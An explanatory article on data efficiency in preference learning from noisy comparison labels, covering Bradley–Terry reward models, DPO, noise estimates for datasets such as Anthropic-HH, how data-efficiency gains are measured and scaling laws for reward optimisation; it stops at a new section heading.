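# Data efficiency in preference learning from small, noisy datasets

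## What are preference pairs, and what makes them noisy?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the marked one. Developers use preference learning for qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise more easily than they can define. Each comparison costs money, and many are wrong. Researchers working on data efficiency study how few comparisons a training method needs and how many wrong ones it can tolerate.

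The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In one example from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), a user who has been asking for date ideas says board games are a great idea and asks for other suggestions. One response offers to invent a customised board game for the couple. The other suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a long walk or cooking together. The original label marks the first response as chosen. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, count this as a plain mistake because the chosen response doesn't answer the question.

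*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that produced two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from it. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response; training then treated the less harmful one as the chosen response. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference was.

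### From comparisons to a trained model

A label records only which response won. To learn from it, a method needs an assumption about how wins relate to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

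Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring $y_c$, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, usually a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, use the same loss:

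$$L_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

$D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $\psi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

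Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model being trained, whose weights are $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The constant $\beta$ is positive, and a larger value keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Im and Li (2025) explain in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that the term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, which measures how much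 more likely a response has become since training began. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this implicit reward in place of $r_\psi$.

Both losses therefore react to a wrong label in the same way. For a reward margin $m$, the slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ has size $1-\sigma(m)$, which determines how strongly a pair pulls on the margin. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2 has a slope of size 0.12. Reversing its label changes the margin to −2 and the size of the slope to 0.88, about seven times as large. Wrong labels pull hardest on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence.

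### The datasets and their sizes

Five public datasets appear often in research on noisy preferences. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives the sizes of all but TL;DR, whose size comes from Stiennon and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pairs | Content | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 169,352 | Conversations with an assistant | Crowdworkers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 81,105 | Responses to harmful prompts in 19 categories | People and AI together |
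| TL;DR | 64,832 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Labellers hired by OpenAI |
| UltraFeedback | 60,917 | Responses from 17 models to instructions and questions | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | Responses to prompts mainly from real users | Crowdworkers, several per pair |

The number of pairs in a dataset varies with the version. For instance, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports 93,000 training pairs for TL;DR. UltraFeedback originally consisted of GPT-4's scores for four responses per prompt, and other researchers later reduced it to pairs.

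5,000 pairs is about 3% of Anthropic-HH and more than half of HelpSteer2. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of $0.67 per human preference label. At that price, labelling the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic-HH once would cost about $108,000, and labelling 5,000 pairs would cost $3,350. Lee and colleagues estimate that a machine-made quality score costs about half a cent when GPT-4o writes the reference answer.

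### Kinds of noise

Label noise is any difference between the recorded preference and the one that training is meant to capture. The simplest form is the random flip, where an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button and so reverses the label, regardless of the pair's content. Im and Li model this with a flip rate ε, the probability that each label in an otherwise clean dataset is reversed. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information.

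Other labels are wrong because the two responses are close in quality. Wang and colleagues give a pair from Anthropic-HH in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. The pair's average margin across ten reward models was 0.0027. Im and Li describe such near-ties with a second model, in which the truly better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and ω measures the annotators' uncertainty. With ω = 1, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, and the worse response gets 38% of labels when the difference is 0.5 but only 5% when it is 3. The standard losses therefore already allow for errors that become rarer as the difference grows, and the frequency of these errors indicates how close the responses are. Random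 flips violate this assumption because they are as common in clear-cut pairs as in close ones.

Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs were and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors annotators noticed. Bai and colleagues saw that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Collecting more labels from the same people averages out random flips but does not remove the bias.

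It can be hard to tell a bias toward length from a real preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that their feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. After controlling for length, people preferred the models' summaries about 5 percentage points less often, or roughly 65% of the time for the larger model. A longer summary may cover more of the post, so part of that 5-point difference could reflect real quality.

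In some pairs neither label can be right. Yeh and colleagues quote a conversation in which a user plans to rob a neighbour's house and asks whether to go late at night. Both responses help with the plan. The interface had no option for "both are bad", so the worker had to pick one, and reversing the label would not fix the pair. Yeh and Li therefore count a pair as low-quality if its prompt or its responses are poor, whatever the label. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) takes a similar approach to Anthropic-HH. Its procedure has GPT-4 judge each pair four times, sets toxic pairs aside, and classes a pair as vague when the judgments split evenly.

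### Why disagreement is not simply error

When two annotators choose differently, it may not mean that one of them made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether disagreement reflects error, using two datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and a fuller version of HelpSteer2 with about 12,000 pairs. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

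They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and broken outputs, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. In a much smaller sample from Anthropic-HH, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of low-agreement pairs to mislabelling, and almost all the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion.

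Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B. 40% of the labels are wrong if the majority preference is treated as correct, but all of them are accurate records of what the hundred people prefer. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these labels exactly gives A a margin of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, over B. In practice, reward models do not seem to learn such small margins. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on every individual label, and both kinds predicted margins about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

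What counts as an error also depends on whose preference the label should record. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and used labellers as proxies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model of annotation, and notes that labellers who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time risked rejection. Under the extension model, a labeller who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake, but if the aim is to learn what users in general want, that disagreement is evidence about their preferences. The choice also affects published data. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which removes contested questions along with careless labels.

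### How much noise there is

Papers often put the noise in Anthropic-HH at 25 to 30%. The figures behind that range measure different things.

Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs at random, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and three members of their laboratory relabelled them. The annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs (95% confidence interval about 18% to 32%) and found both responses bad in another 25%. If the pairs with two bad responses are excluded, the annotators contradicted a third of the original labels. They agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss's κ of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so another three people would have contradicted a somewhat different set of labels.

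Wang and colleagues also arrived at a noise estimate of about 25%, without human relabelling. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic-HH data in different random orders and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for roughly a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average favoured the response labelled as worse, even after training on that label. To check this, they had GPT-4 label a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, on 54.4% of those near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is good evidence that strongly negative margins point to wrong labels, but weaker evidence for the 25% estimate. All ten models learned from the same labels, so any bias those labels share, such as a general preference for long responses, would not show up as noise.

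The upper end of the range, about 28 to 30%, comes from labels made by an AI system. Gao and colleagues list it for Anthropic-HH in a table of published noise rates. It measures how often the AI's labels differed from the reference labels, not how often the crowdworkers made mistakes.

Agreement rates are more widely available. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, based on about 320 comparisons that they suspect were a poor sample. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. For TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Closer supervision may well be part of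 the reason these rates are higher than Anthropic's 63%, but even the TL;DR researchers, who set the task, disagreed with one another on about one pair in four.

Subtracting the agreement rate from one does not generally give the flip rate, because either person can be wrong. If two people independently make mistakes at the same rate ε about a single correct answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 63% then implies ε of about 25%, and 72.6% implies about 16%. If Anthropic's researchers had made no mistakes, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be the full 37%. The calculation does not apply to pairs where people want different things, because those pairs have no single correct answer.

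Different kinds of noise can also produce the same flip rate. The rate is 25% if a quarter of the labels are reversed and the rest are correct, or if half are assigned by coin toss and the rest are correct. A developer could repair the first dataset by finding the reversed labels and switching them back, but the coin-toss labels in the second carry no information about which response is better.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels are "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers from people who have no opinion but were asked for one. They distinguish these from measurement artefacts, genuine preferences, and preferences that people construct on the spot. To tell the four apart, they looked for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once in two datasets of numerical ratings, PRISM (conversations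 with chatbots) and PluriHarms (how harmful prompts are).

In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%). The share was 56% for the median annotator, so the people who contributed most of the repeated ratings must have been more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical exchanges and classed 57% as non-attitudes, such as one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another 32% looked like constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for one neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The 57% and 32% describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, and the classification depends on how the researchers interpreted the content.

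The PluriHarms result bears more directly on training. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise is biased in one direction, so adding labels would not cancel it. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

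The paper also considers the objection that existing tools could handle all this, for example a Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator. It replies that extra parameters still treat an empty response as a noisy measurement of something. It acknowledges that consistency checks can miss differences in interpretation. A person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check while answering a different question from the next annotator. The checks also need repeated items. In the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely sees the same response twice, so a comparable figure can't be computed.

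## How is data efficiency defined and measured?

Researchers call a training method data-efficient for any of three reasons. It may reach the same result as a baseline with fewer labels, reach a better result with the same number, or improve faster as labels are added, so that its lead over the baseline keeps growing. A learning curve, which plots a result against the number of labels, helps distinguish these claims. When two methods' curves are on the same plot, the horizontal distance between them is the saving in labels, the vertical distance is the improvement in the result, and a steeper slope means faster improvement.

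*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) claims that its method needs fewer labels. The method sorts preference pairs by difficulty before DPO training. With 75% of the pairs, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of them on three safety benchmarks, for two models with 8 billion parameters. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a better result from the same number of labels. They built several datasets from UltraFeedback prompts, with one pair per prompt. DPO raised a model's mean score on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.046 when they picked the two responses at random and by 0.127 when they picked responses with a large predicted difference in quality.

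The curriculum paper also found that the reward margin grew faster during training, even with half the pairs. This finding concerns training steps, and a method can need fewer steps without needing fewer labels. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats curves over examples, repetitions and resources separately for this reason. It warns that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" means little unless the writer names the quantity on the horizontal axis.

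### The data-efficiency gain

The data-efficiency gain expresses the horizontal distance as a ratio. Suppose a method reaches result $w$ with $n$ labels, and $N(w)$ is the smallest number of labels with which the baseline reaches the same result. The gain is

$$G(n) = \frac{N(w)}{n}.$$

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used a similar conversion to express the improvement in loss from pre-training as an amount of data. They asked how much data a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss.

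To calculate a gain, it helps to have a formula for each curve. One option is

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fitted to win rates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, an experiment at Google DeepMind. Here $w$ is the win rate against a fixed comparison model, and $a$ is the number of labels at which the trained model ties with it at 50%. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%. Ten times as many labels shrink the remaining distance to 100% by 11% if $b$ is 0.05 and by 21% if $b$ is 0.10.

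The numbers in the following example are invented. Both methods have $a$ = 1,000, but the baseline has $b$ = 0.05 and the new method has $b$ = 0.10.

| Labels | Baseline's win rate | New method's win rate | Labels the baseline needs to match the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 55.4% | 60.3% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 60.3% | 68.5% | 10 million | 100 |
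| 1 million | 64.6% | 74.9% | 1 billion | 1,000 |

If both methods have the same $a$, setting their win rates equal gives a gain of $(n/a)^{b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{base}}-1}$. Here the exponents have a ratio of 2, so the gain is $n/a$, which grows in proportion to the number of labels. If the methods had the same $b$ and different values of $a$, the gain would be $a_{\text{base}}/a_{\text{new}}$ at every point. A single gain figure therefore describes a method fully only when the two curves have the same shape. Otherwise, the figure is incomplete without the number of labels at which it was measured.

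A large gain in data efficiency can also mean only a modest improvement in win rate. At 100,000 labels, the gain of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 8 percentage points. The ratio is so large because the baseline's curve is nearly flat, so the baseline would need 10 million labels to reach the same win rate, 68.5%. Someone with a fixed budget of 100,000 labels would care about the 8 points, while the factor of 100 matters to someone who must reach 68.5% and has to pay for the labels.

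The gain also depends on the result being measured. Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of their selected pairs beat DPO on 60,000 randomly chosen ones, a saving of more than four-fifths of the data. The saving was only about a third for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full original dataset on RewardBench 2, a test of how well they pick out the better response.

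### How far a gain depends on extrapolation

Suppose the largest baseline run in the invented example used 100,000 labels and reached 60.3%. The gain of 10 was therefore measured, but the gain of 100 depends on a baseline run with 10 million labels that nobody has carried out.

Small errors in the fitted curve have large effects at that distance. If the baseline's $b$ were 0.06 instead of 0.05, its win rate at 100,000 labels would be 62.1% instead of 60.3%, and the new method's gain there would fall from 100 to about 22. Chance can easily produce a win-rate difference of that size in a test on 1,000 prompts. If $b$ were 0.04, the baseline's win rate would be 58.4% and the gain would be 1,000. An error of less than 2 percentage points in the win rate, in either direction, therefore spreads the estimated gain over a factor of almost 50.

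*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast of a model's loss with the logarithm of the distance from the data, and that uncertainty about the final loss widens it further. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested this by fitting the same kind of curve several times, each time to 128 training runs of small models. The fits were accurate when extrapolated by a factor of ten, but they diverged further out because each implied a different final loss.

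The formula for $w(n)$ assumes that both methods approach a final win rate of 100%, however slowly. If the baseline in fact levelled off at 65%, no number of labels would take it to 68.5%, and the gain at 100,000 labels would have no finite value. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the evidence, judged it premature to conclude that large neural networks generally follow power laws, and could not rule out exponential curves. It recommended publishing the curves, because one method may beat another only at particular sample sizes.

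That advice also applies to results with no extrapolation. A method that matches the full-data baseline with 75% of the pairs has a gain of 1.33 only if the baseline needs all of them. If the baseline does equally well on 75%, the gain is 1. The baseline may even do better on less data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, tracked DPO scores as the number of pairs grew. Scores on AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Scores on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) had not levelled off by that point. A baseline trained well past its peak is easy to beat with a subset of its data, perhaps even a random one. $N(w)$ therefore has to be the smallest number of labels the baseline needs to reach the result.

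### What to count

Papers count several different things as "labels", the quantity on the horizontal axis so far. The most common is the number of pairs in the final training run. This number is easy to look up, but it can differ greatly from the number of judgments collected. For example, MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs took about 40,000 judgments because four people judged each pair.

Melikidze and colleagues list how many responses a judge must score to produce one pair under each selection rule. Choosing a pair at random requires two scores, and the original UltraFeedback procedure requires four. Pairing the best response with the worst requires scoring all 30 candidates for a prompt, while always preferring a large model's response to a small model's requires no scores. For 60,000 prompts, each rule produces 60,000 pairs, but they require 120,000, 240,000, 1.8 million and zero scores,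 respectively.

The number of pairs also doesn't show how many distinct prompts they cover. *Tulu 3* (2024), another report on open models, found that adding new prompts improved DPO, but adding more responses to the same UltraFeedback prompts brought no significant gain. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions and found that, for a given number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than sampling more solutions to each. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets. DPO on 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no improvement, while runs with 97 and 65 pairs gave tiny ones. These differences are too small to support much alone, but they fit the larger experiments.

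Training repeatedly on the same comparisons does not replace training on new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same final result as one pass. A single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

Money is often the most useful unit because it puts human and machine judgments on one scale. In *Alignment Data Map*, Lee, Kim and colleagues give prices of $0.67 for a human label and about half a cent for a machine-made quality score, so one human label costs as much as about 130 machine scores. At those prices, a method that halves the human labels but adds 100 machine scores for each remaining label would save only about an eighth of the annotation bill.

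A method that needs less annotation can still need more compute. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses from 30 models for every prompt, even when they needed a judgment on only two of the responses. They state that their method mainly saves annotation and that its current version needs more computation at the start than a fixed procedure. The extra computation is worthwhile if experts have to do the labelling, but not if a cheap model can do it.

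### Labels behind the labels

Many methods that train on few preference pairs rely on another model that has already learned from preferences, such as a filter that removes suspicious pairs, a judge that labels new ones, or a seed model from which training starts. The labels used to train that other model should count toward the method's label budget. Otherwise, a developer could make any method look efficient by moving most of the labels into an earlier stage.

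Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 60,000 labelled pairs, buys 20,000 more labels to train a filter, and keeps the 5,000 pairs that the filter rates highest. A model trained on those 5,000 matches a baseline that needs all 60,000. Training is cheaper, and counting only the pairs in the final run gives a gain of 12 (60,000/5,000). But the developer paid for 80,000 labels, more than the baseline needed, so the gain in labels is 0.75 (60,000/80,000).

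If the filter can choose the 5,000 pairs before anyone labels them, the total falls to 25,000 labels and the gain is 2.4. If the same filter then serves ten such projects, it accounts for only 2,000 labels per project, and the gain rises to about 8.6. A reusable filter or judge can therefore save labels, but how many depends on how often developers reuse it and how well it works on the next dataset.

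In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs built from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and then fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The forum data helped most where the human data was scarce, with improvements of more than 10% on some subtasks. The saving is large if the budget counts only labels bought, because the votes were free, but the result for 7,000 examples used more than 15 million comparisons in total. Readers need both counts, because developers in fields without a large public forum can't repeat the first step.

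Labels used for choosing settings also count toward the total. The Olmo 3 developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune, and kept the version that scored best on their development benchmarks. When people compare outputs to make such a choice, their comparisons are part of the label count. They hardly matter in a project with 100,000 training labels, but can be a large part of the total when there are only 2,000.

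### Measuring the dataset itself

Gains in data efficiency are a way to compare methods. To compare datasets, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained the same reward models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a collection of users' votes between chatbots. They measured three properties, which they call scale, label noise and information content.

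Scale is the improvement from using a larger sample of the same dataset. On held-out pairs from the same source, PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7% for each doubling of the data, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, more data often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic-HH. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much the full set improves results over 10 to 25% of it. The same check would show whether a baseline needs all its data.

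The label-noise experiments reversed a random share of the training labels and measured how much accuracy remained. The table gives accuracy with 30% of labels reversed, as a percentage of the best accuracy the same model reached on that dataset.

| Starting model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
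| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant". Their percentages of accuracy retained make the damage look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the best accuracy on a dataset is 70%, a model that keeps 78.9% of it is right about 55% of the time, only 5 points better than guessing. A fairer measure would be the share of the accuracy above 50% that the model keeps, which in this example is a quarter.

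The reward models also became less confident as the share of reversed labels grew, with their predicted probabilities moving toward 0.5. Accuracy measures only which response gets the higher score, so it can stay nearly the same while the gap between the scores shrinks. Predictions for Anthropic-HH and LMSYS moved toward 0.5 faster than those for the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as a hint that the Anthropic-HH labels contained more noise to begin with.

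They measured a pair's information content by how much its two responses differ. They turned each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is close to 1 when the texts have much the same content. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8 counted as "high information". Anthropic-HH had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on high-information pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped only the smallest model and made little difference for models with 1 billion parameters or more. Similar wording is a rough guide to how informative a label is, because two solutions to an equation may differ in a single digit and the label that identifies the correct one is still informative.

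### Why gains flatten

Most of these curves rise quickly and then slow down. In 2022, Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy of their reward models on helpfulness data with

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point, whether it means buying 5,000 more comparisons or 500,000. Part of the slowdown may come from the test. If a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score only 75%.

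Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the final reward depends on the amount of data. They labeled comparisons with a gold reward model, a strong model that stands in for true human preference, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size they tried did little better than chance. Above that, the models improved with more data, but the researchers found no simple law like the one for model size.

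Two years later, Hou and colleagues reported a plateau in the reinforcement learning stage. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with more than 200,000 prompts and checked its scores along the way. The reward rose throughout, but most of the improvement on mathematics and coding tests came early. Larger models also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. They concluded that RLHF scaled less well than pre-training and suspected that errors in the reward model were the cause. A fixed reward model scored every response, so the extra prompts added no new human judgments and the plateau is not a result about preference labels. When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more data, it kept improving, and almost linearly as they added new questions.

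Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing law for the number of comparisons. They find that the achievable improvement in reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget. The budget limits how far the trained model's distribution of responses may move from the reference model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

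The intuition comes from picking the largest of several random numbers. If the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and for large $m$ the best of $m$ is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

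Preference data limits how many responses a model can choose among. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. So even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, which gives the $\log M$ term. The divergence budget sets a separate limit. Always picking the best of $N$ responses produces a divergence of about $\log N - 1$ when $N$ is large, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among a number of responses that grows as $e^K$. The best of that many lies roughly $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean. Whichever limit is tighter determines the result. In full, the upper bound is

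$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement in average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable dataset gets within a constant factor of this bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every possible pair, which reveals the full ranking.

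The proof covers noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. Such noise changes only the constant in the lower bound, so the law keeps the same shape. The theorem does not cover random flips, which violate that model.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of them. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored the picks. With clean labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak score ($R^2$). In a further test on the two smaller models, Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, and a straight line still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation.

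The experiment rules out power-law growth much more firmly than it rules out plain $\log M$. For the smallest model with clean labels, $R^2$ was 0.99 for $\sqrt{\log M}$, 0.80 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.57 for $M$, so growth is clearly much slower than the usual powers of $M$. But $\log M$ also reached 0.99, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. $\sqrt{\log M}$ has better support from the larger models and the theory. All the labels came from a reward model, and the experiment tested selection among existing responses rather than training a language model.

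The law gives a sense of what more data buys. Suppose that $K$ is large enough not to matter, and drop the constants. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 pairs multiplies the improvement by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{8.01}} \approx 1.25.$$

Increasing the number of pairs a hundredfold raises the improvement by about 25%. If $K$ were 8, the limit would take effect at about 3,000 pairs, and the other 297,000 would add nothing. The dropped constants can matter, though. If only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt ($p$ = 0.01), the same increase in data raises the upper bound by about 45%. The lines fitted in the experiment also have a free starting point, so they confirm the shape of the curve but not the 25% figure.

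The same $M$ can also cover different numbers of prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and 3,000 pairs covered ten. With one pair per prompt, 3,000 pairs would cover 3,000 prompts. New prompts seem to help more than new responses to old ones, so a curve for such a dataset could start higher and flatten earlier.

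Other causes of flattening have less to do with statistics. The Olmo 3 developers link the fall in some scores after 100,000 pairs to over-optimisation, because a larger dataset also means more training steps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) points to data quality, reporting that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets together did worse than one trained on the developers' curated mixture.

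The test can also affect whether a curve flattens. In the WorldPM experiment, with up to 15 million pairs, the loss kept falling as a power law on tests where one response contained a planted error or failed to address the question. On questions with a verifiable answer, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend at any model size. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because the reward models' scores depended less on length and presentation as the data grew, while some test labels still favoured longer or richer responses.

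## How many extra pairs does label noise cost?

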